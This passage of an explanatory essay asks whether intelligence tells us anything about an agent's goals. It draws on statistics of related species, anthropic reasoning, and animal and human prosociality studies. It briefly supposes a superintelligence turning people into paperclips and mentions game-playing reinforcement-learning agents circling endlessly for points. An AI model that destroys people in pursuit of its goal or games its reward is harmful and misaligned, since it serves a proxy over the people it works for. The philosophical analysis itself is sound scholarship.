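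Häggström thinks the thesis is more vulnerable to a combination of three philosophical views, nicknamed the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The views are that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them. If all three are true, the paperclip-maker would discover that it ought to stop making paperclips and would do so.

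Philosophers are divided on these views. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths of this kind. Forty-one percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate whoever makes them. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. The real share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely to reject internalism.

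Dung's main objection is that internalism is a claim about what *counts* as a moral judgement. Internalists usually accept that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics and be completely unmoved by them. They deny only that the professor sincerely judges that anyone ought to do anything. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, a conclusion Dung describes as "not comforting."

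The Tall Order therefore depends on using "know" in the same sense throughout. If knowing a moral truth includes being moved by it, then intelligence alone may not be enough to know it. Bostrom similarly argues that a brilliant planner might lack a faculty that full moral understanding requires.

Even if the Tall Order is true, it might not save us. Häggström cites Bostrom's worry that pleasure could be the only good. A perfectly moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to convert all available matter, including us, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure.

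The thesis could also be false even if minds don't all end up with the same goal. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that a superintelligence that revises its goals might settle on one of several stable goals. Designers would then have less freedom than Bostrom's thesis implies, and would need to start the system close to a good stable goal.

Dung thinks that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a mind needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that moral learning and other learning are entangled, but he does not claim that a superintelligence must be moral. Dung sees some evidence against the need for particular goals in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Developers can train systems to pursue nearly any reward, and some video-game programs have moved in circles indefinitely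 to collect points. Dung leaves open whether a system with all the abilities of a superintelligence could also be trained to pursue nearly any reward.

None of these arguments depends on a sample of minds, so surveying other animals, such as elephants, would not help either side. Müller and Cannon appeal to the fact that people revise their goals, but they need only one person who has done so.

### "Orthogonal" and "uncorrelated"

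Bostrom's graph is based on the geometric meaning of "orthogonal", which describes lines that meet at right angles. In statistics, people often use the word for uncorrelated variables, which suggests a much stronger thesis, that we can learn nothing about a mind's goals from its intelligence.

Some of the original wording is easy to misread. Bostrom writes that agents can "freely vary" in intelligence and final goals. Armstrong argues that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. This could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that intelligence barely affects which goals are likely.

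Two small online polls of effective altruists, whose movement has long worried about AI, are weak evidence that the misreading is common. In one, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. Some may have understood "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication", which would be a correct reading. When the pollster reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. But someone had commented early on that the claim of no statistical relationship was clearly false, which probably discouraged others from choosing it. Given these problems and the small number of answers, we can't use the polls to estimate how widespread the confusion is.

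The two readings differ as follows:

- **Possibility:** for more or less any level of intelligence i and any goal g, a mind with both could exist.
- **Independence:** in some stated population of minds, P(g | i) = P(g), so learning how intelligent a mind is does not change the probability that it has goal g.

The orthogonality thesis can be true even if intelligence and final goals are correlated. Height and weight are correlated, yet many tall people are light and many short people are heavy. Kornai argues that humans' freedom to choose their final goals largely confirms the thesis, but that goals and intelligence are unlikely to be entirely uncorrelated.

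If 95 percent of minds at every level of intelligence were benevolent, intelligence and benevolence would be independent, yet benevolence would be common. A pessimist who starts from independence must therefore also assume that benevolence is rare. The usual reason given is that benevolent goals make up a tiny part of all possible goals, but this is a counting argument and needs a separate defence.

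Benevolent animals therefore cannot refute the orthogonality thesis, since the thesis allows for a kind and clever elephant. Even if every intelligent animal on Earth were kind, this would not show that an unkind one was impossible.

The thesis also does not imply that benevolence is rare. If developers learned to build benevolent superintelligences and never built any other kind, every superintelligence in existence would be benevolent. Bostrom's thesis could still be true, because a machine that cared only about counting sand would still be possible.

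## Why related cases say little about how common a trait is

A kind elephant, whale or ape may be evidence about how common benevolence is among intelligent minds, though none of them can refute the orthogonality thesis. How much evidence they provide together depends on whether they are three separate cases or one case counted three times.

Francis Galton raised this problem in 1888, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a paper on the marriage customs of about 350 peoples to the Anthropological Institute in London. Tylor had found that certain customs tended to occur together, and argued that they were connected. Galton asked how independent the peoples were of one another. Some might have borrowed their customs from neighbours, and others might have inherited them from a shared ancestral people. If ten tribes got the same two customs from one source, they would count as only one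 case of the customs occurring together.

Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. It arises on a small scale if you ask two people in the same household whether they watch television, because their answers will usually match. One partial remedy is to choose cases that are far apart. George Murdock and Douglas White started with about 1,200 peoples, sorted into roughly 200 clusters of closely related societies, and chose a sample of 186 cultures, though even these share some history.

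### Forty species worth about three

Species have a family tree too, and many biologists long ignored it in their statistics. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, showed how badly this could mislead them. Suppose a biologist measures eight species to see whether brain size rises with body size. If all eight split from one ancestor at the same moment and then evolved independently, an ordinary regression works. If they are four pairs of close relatives, the graph has only about four independent points. The ordinary test assumes six degrees of freedom (the number of points, minus two for fitting a line) when the right number is closer to two, so it produces significant results too often.

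In Felsenstein's worst case, 40 species fall into two groups of 20 close relatives, and two traits evolve at random, independently of each other. A plot of all 40 species shows a clear upward slope, which is significant at the 5 percent level in an ordinary regression. But within each group there is no slope. The whole pattern comes from the gap between the two groups, and a straight line will always pass through two points. Felsenstein calculated that the graph contains "more nearly 3 than 40" independent points.

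Random sampling doesn't help. If two species each give rise to 100 nearly identical daughter species, and a biologist who doesn't know this draws 50 of the 200 at random, the sample is fair but still contains only two species' worth of information. A test based on ranks, which many people expect to be more robust, did hardly any better on the 40 species.

Felsenstein allowed one exception. If a trait responds almost at once to the current environment, the ancestor no longer influences it, and even close relatives count as separate cases. This exception could apply to benevolence if natural selection quickly removed care for others wherever it gave no evolutionary advantage. If a species still had it, that would be evidence about the species' present way of life and not just about its ancestor. Felsenstein doubted that traits often respond so fast, and thought anyone who relies on this assumption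 should say so openly.

### Independent contrasts

Felsenstein's solution was to compare the differences between related species. Two sister species started out the same, so subtracting one's trait value from the other's cancels whatever they inherited from their common ancestor. The remaining difference arose after they split, and it is independent of the difference between another pair of sister species elsewhere on the tree.

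The method assumes that traits drift up and down at random, so that the variance of the change on a branch is proportional to the branch's length. It goes as follows:

1. Pick two species that are each other's closest relatives on the tree. For each trait, subtract one species' value from the other's.
2. Divide the difference by the square root of the total length of their two branches, because species that have been apart for longer should differ more. The result is a *contrast*.
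3. Replace the two species with their ancestor. Estimate its value as the average of theirs, giving more weight to the species on the shorter branch.
4. Lengthen the ancestor's own branch a little, because its value is only an estimate. If the two branches above it have lengths v₁ and v₂, add v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂).
5. Repeat until one point is left. A tree of n species yields n − 1 contrasts.

*Independent Contrasts* (Lewis 2024), a set of lecture slides, gives a numerical example. Species A, B, C and D have values of 28, 32, 19 and 17 for trait X, and −96, −92, 140 and 146 for trait Y. The ordinary test finds a significant negative correlation (P = 0.034). Now suppose that A and B are sister species, that C and D are too, and that each pair split one unit of time ago, after the two pairs' ancestors had been separate for twelve units.

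| Comparison | Difference in X | Difference in Y | Divide by | Contrast in X | Contrast in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | 4 | 4 | √2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| C minus D | 2 | −6 | √2 | 1.4 | −4.2 |
| Ancestor of A and B minus ancestor of C and D | 12 | −237 | √25 | 2.4 | −47.4 |

The correlation among the three contrasts is −0.59, and P rises to 0.41, far from significant. (We calculate this correlation around zero rather than the average because the order in which we subtract species is arbitrary.) Nearly all of the original pattern came from one old evolutionary split.

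### How many independent species a tree is worth

Contrasts help show whether two traits change together, but we can learn less from related cases about how *common* a trait is or what its average value is.

Suppose we measure a trait in n species. Each measurement has variance σ², and any two species have correlation r, which says how well we can predict one from the other. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent species would have variance σ²/m. If we set the two equal and solve for m, we get the effective sample size:

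n_e = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 species and a correlation of r = 0.5 between each pair, the effective sample size is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. As the number of species n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/r, so adding more species can never raise it above 2. This is because each species' value has a part it shares with the others and a part of its own. Averaging over more species cancels out the individual parts but leaves the shared part.

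| Correlation r | 5 species | 20 species | 1,000 species | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

On a real tree, some species are more closely related than others, so no single r fits every pair. In *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, Ané (2008) calculated the effective sample size for this case, again assuming that traits drift at random. For estimating the size of the ancestral flower, 25 plant species gave only as much information as 5.5 independent ones, which makes the margin of error more than twice as wide as it would be with 25 independent species. For a tree of 49 mammals, the effective sample size was 6.1.

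Ané also proved that the effective sample size of any such tree has an upper limit. If k branches leave the root, the shortest has length t, and the tree has depth T, the effective sample size cannot exceed kT/t. For example, if two lineages leave the root and each runs for half the tree's depth before branching again, the limit is four. Choosing species well helps, since 15 carefully picked ones from either of Ané's trees gave nearly as much information as the full set.

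The figure depends on what we want to estimate. Bartoszek (2015), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, compared three definitions and found that the same 49 mammals counted as 6.1, 9.4 or 14.1. Bartoszek's simulations also show the ceiling under the definition Ané used, with 16 species on a symmetrical tree worth 2.8 independent ones and 128 species worth 3.0. Felsenstein's exception appears in the simulations too. On a randomly branching tree of 125 species, the effective sample size was 6.6 for a freely drifting trait, but 22.9 for one that selection pulled towards an optimum at a moderate rate.

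Ané proved that if two traits drift along the evolutionary tree, the estimate of how they change together keeps improving as we add species. Each pair of sister species provides another test of whether the species that gained more of one trait also gained more of the other. So biologists could in principle learn a good deal from related animals about whether intelligence and care for others rise together, and still know very little about how common such care is among intelligent minds.

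These results all concern traits measured on a scale, like body size. For traits that a species either has or lacks, Bartoszek repeats an older warning that the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of separate evolutionary changes. If a trait arose only once, it counts as one case, even if ten thousand species now have it.

### One origin, three origins, twenty origins

If we treat intelligence and benevolence as traits that a species has or lacks, we can work out exactly what the number of origins does to a distributional claim. Let p be the chance that an independent origin of intelligence comes with benevolence. Suppose we start out with no idea what p is and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If we then observe k independent origins and every one comes with benevolence, Bayes' theorem gives:

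- a probability density for p of (k + 1)pᵏ
- an average value for p of (k + 1)/(k + 2)
- a chance of 1 − (1/2)ᵏ⁺¹ that p is more than one half, which would mean that most origins of intelligence come with benevolence.

Now suppose we find twenty intelligent, benevolent species that all inherited both traits from one ancestor. Given that the ancestor had both traits, its descendants were bound to have them too, so the twenty species count as one success, and the probability of everything we have seen is p, not p²⁰.

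| What we observe | Average value of p | Chance that p exceeds one half | Is an intelligent, benevolent mind possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty species, one origin | 2/3 | 3/4 | Yes |
| Three species, three origins | 4/5 | 15/16 | Yes |
| Twenty species, twenty origins | 21/22 | All but 1 in 2 million | Yes |

The species in every row of the table show that the trait can exist, though one species would have been enough to show this. The strength of the evidence about how common the trait is depends almost entirely on how many times it arose independently, so three unrelated species provide better evidence than twenty related ones.

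With so few origins, the starting assumption also matters a great deal. Suppose a sceptic's initial estimate of p averages 10 percent, with a density of 9(1 − p)⁸. One benevolent origin raises that average to 18 percent, while someone who started with no idea is now at 67 percent. After three benevolent origins, the averages are 31 and 80 percent. After twenty they still differ, at 70 and 95 percent, but both people now think benevolence is probably the usual result.

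Pessimists have to count in the same way. Twenty callous species with one callous ancestor count as a single failure, which lowers the average only from 1/2 to 1/3. We also learn less from a mixed record than from a uniform one. With two benevolent origins and one callous one, the average is 3/5 and the chance that p exceeds 1/2 is 11/16.

The calculation assumes that descendants always keep what they inherit, but some of the twenty species could have lost their benevolence. If none did, that is some evidence that intelligent animals tend to keep it once they have it. This would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show how often animals that evolved intelligence independently would be benevolent to begin with.

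Separate origins may not be fully independent either. Felsenstein pointed out that the same weather or predators can push different lineages in the same direction. Even with twenty origins, we would learn about p only for minds that evolved.

### Traits that each arose once

The standard tests for yes-or-no traits often fail to count origins instead of species. The best known, which Mark Pagel published in 1994, fits two models to a family tree. In the *independent* model, each trait appears and disappears at rates that don't depend on the other trait. In the *correlated* model, the rates for each trait depend on whether the other is present. If the correlated model fits much better, researchers usually conclude that the evolution of one trait affected the other.

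In 2015 Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn showed that Pagel's test can report a strong association between two traits that each arose only once. In their simplest example, which they called Darwin's scenario, mammals have fur and a distinctive set of middle ear bones, and other living animals have neither. Each trait may have arisen once, for unrelated reasons, and thousands of species then inherited both. The test will still nearly always find that the traits are linked.

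Boyko and Beaulieu (2022), in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, repeated the demonstration on simulated trees of 100 species. In each tree, one group of 40 to 60 related species had both traits and every other species had neither. Across 100 data sets, the correlated model received 92.5 percent of the statistical support on average. They also tried a variant in which one trait arose once and the other came and went many times, but only within that group. Support for the correlated model rose to 99.96 percent. The independent model never had the most support in either set-up.

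The test goes wrong because it counts a single coincidence as strong evidence that two traits are linked. If the traits are unrelated, both are unlikely to arise on the same branch. A change that could happen anywhere on the tree has about a 1 percent chance of landing on a branch that makes up 1 percent of the tree's total length. The correlated model fits better because it can explain why both changes happened there. But such coincidences are easy to find if one looks for them. Mammals also produce milk, so a researcher could pair milk with fur, or with ear bones, and get the same result. Likewise, if apes, elephants and whales had all inherited both cleverness and kindness from one ancient mammal, the test could report a strong link between the two based on that one ancestor.

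Independent contrasts have a similar weakness because they correct for the slow drift that the method assumes, but not for a sudden jump. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018) showed this in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*. They took a tree like Felsenstein's, with two groups of species and two unrelated traits, and added a single jump on the branch leading to one of the groups. The larger the jump, the more often the contrasts gave a significant result. In the four-species example above, if the old split had changed X by 120 instead of 12, the correlation among the three contrasts would have been −0.98 (P = 0.016), entirely because of one event.

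Uyeda and colleagues propose that researchers should also fit a model in which one-off events produced the pattern, and check whether a general relationship explains the data better. Gardner and Organ (2021) tested a wider range of methods, and all of them produced false correlations when the species had inherited their traits from a single event. Gardner and Organ attributed this to the combinations that never occur, such as fur without the ear bones. If no species has a combination, researchers can't tell from the data how quickly species gain or lose it.

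Boyko and Beaulieu are more optimistic about a statistical fix. They think the independent model fits worse than the correlated one because it assumes that traits change at the same rates everywhere on the tree, which is untrue if only one group changes. They added a model in which the two traits are unrelated but a hidden factor makes the rates differ across the tree. This greatly reduced the false support for a correlation. They also found that the independent and correlated models for Darwin's scenario become identical once the combinations that never occur are removed.

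A better model can stop a test from reporting a link that the data don't support, but researchers still can't tell from one event whether the link is real. For that, they need traits that changed several times. *Correlation with a limited set of behavioral niches explains the convergence*, a 2023 study of tarantulas and their relatives, is a careful example of work with such traits. It first compared separate pairs of species that differed in body shape or behaviour, trying 1,000 ways of choosing the pairs and keeping the least favourable result. Only the associations that survived went on to a second round of tests, with 22 competing models.

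### Whoever asks must have evolved

Another bias arises because only intelligent beings can count cases of intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine the argument that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so before long. The argument assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. But even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who wondered about the question would live on a planet where it had evolved. Our existence therefore shows that intelligence can evolve, but not how easily.

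Shulman and Bostrom derive this conclusion from the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, a disputed principle that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class. If the class is "evolved intelligent beings", all its members will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however likely or unlikely that was. Finding this out is therefore no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves.

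The rival view adds the *Self-Indication Assumption*, that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, so on this view our existence would be overwhelming evidence that it does. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. You find yourself in one of the first ten. With the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the probability of heads is 100/101, because if the coin had landed tails, you would probably be in a higher-numbered room. With the Self-Indication Assumption as well, the probability is one half, because the first ten rooms hold ten people either way.

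Philosophers have not settled this dispute. The Self-Indication Assumption has some odd consequences. For example, anyone who assigns even slight credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like them must become certain of it. But the claim that our existence is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves depends on rejecting the assumption.

Animals outside our own ancestry are better evidence, because we would be here to ask the question even if they had never evolved. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. Suppose it is equally likely that 1 percent or 100 percent of planets like ours have it. Finding it on Earth then makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Similarly, the separate evolution of clever octopuses and crows counts against the idea that everything after the first nervous systems was luck. Galton's problem limits this argument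 too. The common ancestor of all these animals already had nerve cells, which evolved only once, and it may have had some other rare feature that made their later intelligence possible.

Shulman and Bostrom don't discuss benevolence, but their reasoning applies to it. We can count humans as one benevolent origin of intelligence. If callous species are just as likely to develop science and ask how common kindness is, our kindness was not guaranteed, so it counts as one success. The average value of p is then 2/3, as in the first row of the table of origins. But perhaps a species can develop science only if its members look after their young for years and care about their companions. In that case, everyone who asks will come from a benevolent species, however rare such species are. On the Self-Sampling Assumption, our kindness is then no evidence about p, and the average stays at 1/2. On the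 Self-Indication Assumption, the average is 2/3 again, because a higher p means more observers like us.

If we and chimpanzees inherited our concern for others from the same ancestor, and nobody without that concern could have asked how common it is, then anyone in our position would find kind relatives too. Chimpanzees would therefore add little evidence on that question.

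## Whether intelligence goes with benevolence among humans and other animals

We can learn little from related animals about how common benevolence is, but by comparing enough of them we can in principle learn whether it rises with intelligence. Researchers comparing species have found no sign that more intelligent animals are kinder. Among people, they have found a link, though it is mostly small.

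### A handle that feeds somebody else

Species are hard to compare because researchers usually test them in different ways, and small changes to a test can change the result. In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) therefore gave the same test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including lemurs, monkeys, chimpanzees and kindergarten children in Zurich.

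For the animals, the researchers put a board on sloping rails outside the cage. An animal that pulls a handle brings the board within reach, but the board slides away when the animal lets go. During training, the food sits close to the handle, so an animal can hold on with one hand and eat with the other. In the test, the food is more than two arm's lengths from the handle, so the animal holding the handle can't reach it, and its companions can eat only while that animal holds on.

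The researchers alternated five test sessions of 70 trials with five control sessions that had no food on the board, to see whether the animals pulled just for fun. If a group kept delivering a lot of food, the researchers also ran sessions in which a barrier kept all the animals from reaching the food. An animal that pulled to feed others should gradually stop during those sessions. A group's score was the percentage of trials in the last two test sessions in which an animal delivered food, counting only animals that pulled significantly more often in test sessions than in control sessions.

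Burkart and colleagues then asked what predicted the scores, using a regression that corrects for shared ancestry. The best predictor by far was how much animals other than the mother help to care for infants. The researchers used brain size as a stand-in for intelligence because it correlates with primates' performance on cognitive tests. On its own, a larger brain was weakly associated with less helping, and this association disappeared when the model also included infant care.

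They compared the models by AICc, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Among the non-human primates, the brain-size model scored 19.9 points worse than the infant-care model. A gap of Δ points means that the better model has e^(Δ/2) times as much support from the data, which here is about 21,000 times. The second-best model, based on whether a species forms pair bonds, scored 16 points worse than the infant-care model, a factor of about 3,000.

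The evidence linking shared infant care to helpfulness is weaker than it looks. In the sample, the monkeys with the most shared care are marmosets and tamarins, which belong to one family and may have inherited both traits from one ancestor. Correcting for shared ancestry can't rule out that the traits arose together once by coincidence, as with fur and ear bones in mammals. Humans provide a fairly good second case, since the children's score was less than one standard deviation from the score predicted from the other primates.

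The evidence against brain size as the explanation holds whether or not infant care is the right one. Marmosets have small brains even for monkeys, yet in an earlier study they delivered food in 61 percent of trials. Capuchins, which are known for their skill with tools, did so in 3 percent.

Bonobos did no better than capuchins, despite their reputation as the gentle apes. Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues gave the test to 13 bonobos in a Belgian zoo (*Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, 2022). Three young bonobos delivered a total of eight pieces of grape in 350 trials, and the adults delivered none. In a second test, bonobos could choose between feeding only themselves and also feeding a companion, without losing anything themselves. They chose the generous option no more often when the companion could reach the food than when a panel blocked it.

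### Crows and parrots

Crows and parrots are a useful check because their ancestors separated from ours long ago. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020), in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, adapted the test for 72 birds of eight species in the crow family. A seesaw replaced the handle, and a bird that landed on one perch made food available at another. Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, did the same with 39 parrots of four species. Where the table gives two percentages, the researchers tested two groups.

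| Species | Trials in which a bird delivered food | Helpers at the nest | Nests in colonies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | 98%, 64% | Yes | Yes |
| Carrion crow | 57% | Yes | No |
| Eurasian jackdaw | 33% | No | Yes |
| Rook | 2% | No | Yes |
| New Caledonian crow | 70%, 0% | Probably not | No |
| Common raven | 21% | No | No |
| Large-billed crow | 16% | No | No |
| Siberian jay | 0%, 0% | No | No |
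| Eclectus parrot | 98% | Yes | No |
| Blue-headed macaw | 94% | No | No |
| Galah | 78% | No | Yes |
| African grey parrot | 25% | No | No |

All three species with helpers at the nest scored above 50 percent, which fits the primate result. But three species is a very small sample, and the macaws and one group of New Caledonian crows scored just as high without helpers. Colonial nesting went with more helping among male crows and their relatives, but with less among parrots.

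Horn and colleagues also fitted a model that included the birds' family tree, and ancestry explained very little of the variation in helping. When they repeated the analysis leaving out one species at a time, their main result held in most cases, but not when they left out the jackdaws. Brucks and colleagues made no statistical correction for ancestry, but they chose parrots whose last common ancestor lived at least 60 million years ago, which reduces the problem of shared ancestry.

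Neither study included intelligence as a predictor, so neither gives an effect size for it. Horn and colleagues see no reason to think the less helpful species are less clever. Ravens and New Caledonian crows are among the best problem-solvers of all birds, and their groups scored from 0 to 70 percent.

Some of these scores also change a lot between tests. When Brucks and colleagues repeated the test 2 to 10 weeks later, the African greys rose from 25 to 83 percent and the galahs fell from 78 to 47. The make-up of a group matters too. *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance* (Burkart, 2015), a study of 49 marmosets, found that groups with more female helpers delivered less food. With only one or two groups for most species, it's hard to tell whether a high score reflects the species or just the group tested.

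### Why delivering food is weak evidence of caring

Four of the parrots learned to use the test to get food for themselves. Every sixth trial offered food to whichever bird was on the working perch, to keep the birds interested. The four birds learned in the control sessions that stepping on the perch ended an ordinary trial early and brought their own food sooner, so they did it repeatedly. Two of them were eclectus parrots, the most generous species in the table. Without those two, the eclectus parrots' delivery rate over all the test sessions drops from 99 to 49 percent.

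A bird that means to feed its companions may still want something in return. Horn and colleagues suggest that males may give food away to advertise their strength or to obtain matings, and that females may do so to keep useful helpers in the group. If the birds have these aims in mind, feeding others is a means and not a final goal. But these may only be the reasons why natural selection favoured generous birds. In that case, feeding others could still be a final goal for the birds, just as a parent's devotion to its young is real even though it also spreads the parent's genes.

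Researchers call such behaviour "prosocial", but that doesn't establish real concern for others. As *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* explains, many researchers require only that the act be voluntary and intentional, whatever its goal. The case for real concern is probably strongest for marmosets. According to *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, adults often hold out food, call the young and wait for them to come and take it.

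A low score is also poor evidence that an animal doesn't care. Only 3 of the 12 rooks got used to the apparatus. Chimpanzees tend to do badly when they have to choose between a selfish and a generous option, yet *Individual Goffin´s cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana) show flexible targeted helping* cites experiments in which chimpanzees opened a door so that a partner could get food, or pressed a button to give another chimpanzee juice. Carrion crows and azure-winged magpies did well on the seesaw but showed no generosity when they had to pass tokens to a partner. African greys helped in an earlier token test and blue-headed macaws did not, but their results were later reversed.

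Even if such behaviour counts as benevolence, it doesn't take much intelligence. *Prosocial behavior in competitive fish* reports that archerfish, which have no cerebral cortex, also make generous choices.

### Octopuses and their relatives

Many octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, our most distant intelligent relatives, solve problems, find their way around and use tools.

Many biologists think that large brains evolved to handle life in groups, with its alliances and rivalries. If that were the only route to intelligence, every intelligent animal would descend from social ancestors, and intelligence might usually come with some care for companions. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, tested this social explanation of brain size on 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. They searched 3,933 papers for data and fitted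 models that account for body size and shared ancestry.

Species that live on or near the seafloor, where food is richer and more varied, had larger brains than species of the open water. The difference was 0.58 standard deviations, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.08 to 1.07. Species that live in groups had, if anything, smaller brains than solitary ones (−0.26, with an interval of −0.60 to 0.17). The result was similar among squid and cuttlefish alone, so clever, solitary octopuses were not the only reason for it.

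These animals have little opportunity for friendship. Most live largely alone, and many die after breeding once. Researchers have seen cannibalism in at least 21 of the 79 species, and nobody has good data for most of the others. Some of these animals are still good at solving problems, so this kind of problem-solving doesn't require living in groups.

Basava and colleagues measured brains and habits, not motives, so their findings don't show that octopuses care about nobody. A solitary animal may have few chances to help others. Octopus mothers typically guard their eggs until they hatch, often without eating, which at least looks like devotion. Octopuses also don't show that intelligence and group life are unrelated in general, since the two may well be connected in primates. And because octopuses are far less capable than humans, they leave open whether a solitary species could ever develop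 language or science.

### Intelligence and psychopathy

Psychologists can measure individual people much better than they can measure species. Their closest measure of missing benevolence is psychopathy, a group of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse and manipulativeness. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley listed good intelligence among its features in an influential early description in 1941, and brilliant psychopaths have been common in films since then.

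The data don't support this picture. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of many studies and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, so more intelligent people are, on average, very slightly less psychopathic. An earlier version of the analysis, which gave the same figure, drew on 105 correlations and 27,094 people across psychopathy and related disorders. A previous meta-analysis had found no link, but it left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and children.

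If intelligence and psychopathy both follow the usual bell curves and their correlation r is negative, the chance that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also the less psychopathic is 1/2 + arcsin(|r|)/π. For r = −0.07, this is 52 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected if the traits were uncorrelated.

A total psychopathy score mixes traits that have little to do with one another. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that more intelligent people tended to score lower on the emotional part, which covers callousness and lack of empathy (r = −0.16), but higher on the interpersonal part, which covers charm, lying and manipulation (r = 0.14). Each figure comes from only about 6 to 12 studies. The first is more relevant to benevolence, and it raises the odds in the bet to 55 percent. The second fits the idea that intelligence is skill at choosing means, since a good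 liar has to keep track of what other people believe.

Intelligence was also lower among people with antisocial personality disorder (−0.13), a diagnosis based mostly on harmful behaviour. That may be partly because of poor planning, or because cleverer offenders are harder to catch. Someone who scores low on all these measures may still not help others.

### Intelligence and generosity

The strongest evidence that intelligence goes with benevolence comes from Sweden. The economists Elinder and Erixson compared the cognitive test scores of 1.2 million people with records of whether they gave to charity, voted and owned an environmentally friendly car. According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), people who scored one standard deviation above average, higher than 84 percent of the population, were 40 percent more likely than average scorers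 to give, 31 percent more likely to vote and 14 percent more likely to own such a car. If 20 in 100 average scorers gave, 28 in 100 of the higher scorers would.

The links remained when Elinder and Erixson compared twins with each other. Like comparing sister species, this removes the effects of whatever the pair shares, such as the twins' parents and childhood home. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* reports that income did not explain the links, but education explained part of them.

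Voting and driving a cleaner car are weak signs of benevolence, since people also vote in their own interest and drive cleaner cars to save on fuel. Giving to charity is a better sign. In a smaller survey, people with higher scores also described themselves as more altruistic, though they may just be better at giving answers that sound good.

Intelligence may also affect *how* people help more than whether they want to. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026) looked at several groups, including effective altruists and people known for extraordinary altruism. People who reasoned better and people with more empathy both tended to favour giving that is fair and does a lot of good. The links with self-reported everyday helping were often weaker and sometimes negative. Working out which charity saves the most lives takes more intelligence than everyday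 help such as carrying a neighbour's shopping.

### When cooperation pays

More intelligent people also cooperate more in experiments. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) sorted volunteers into groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar, and had the members play games with each other repeatedly. The more intelligent groups cooperated much more in the long run.

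In these games, players could benefit from cooperating. Suppose that in each round two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After every round there is a 75 percent chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 12 points each. A player who cheats at once gets 5, but if the partner then cheats in every later round, the remaining three rounds bring only 1 point per round, for a total of 8. A completely selfish player who thinks ahead will therefore cooperate.

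If the chance of another round were only 25 percent, cooperating would bring 4 points and cheating about 5.3, so the same selfish player would cheat. A benevolent player might cooperate in both games. Proto and colleagues found that intelligence mattered most when players had to weigh a quick gain against a later loss, as we would expect if it mainly helped them plan.

In a related experiment, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told players how intelligent their partners were. Cooperation fell because the more intelligent players had less trust in partners who were less able. In another game, where both players gain by agreeing but each prefers a different agreement, the more intelligent players tried to force the agreement they preferred, at least when the two agreements paid fairly similar amounts. This behaviour is hard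 to explain if their earlier cooperation came mainly from concern for the other player, though it doesn't prove callousness, since it is reasonable to be wary of a partner who may make mistakes.

### A million people and one species

Intelligence goes with generosity among Swedes but not with helping across primate species. These findings are compatible because the first compares individuals within one species and the second compares different species. Swedes all belong to a species that shares the care of its children, but they differ in schooling and many other ways that could affect both test scores and giving. Primate species differ in how they raise their young, which seems to matter much more for helping than brain size does.

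In our own species' history, kindness may have helped produce intelligence, rather than the other way round. Burkart and colleagues think that our ancestors were already about as clever as other apes when they began to share childcare. In their view, sharing childcare made our ancestors more willing to help one another, and the resulting cooperation led to language, teaching and greater intelligence. This is plausible, but the test scores of living primates can't confirm the order of events.

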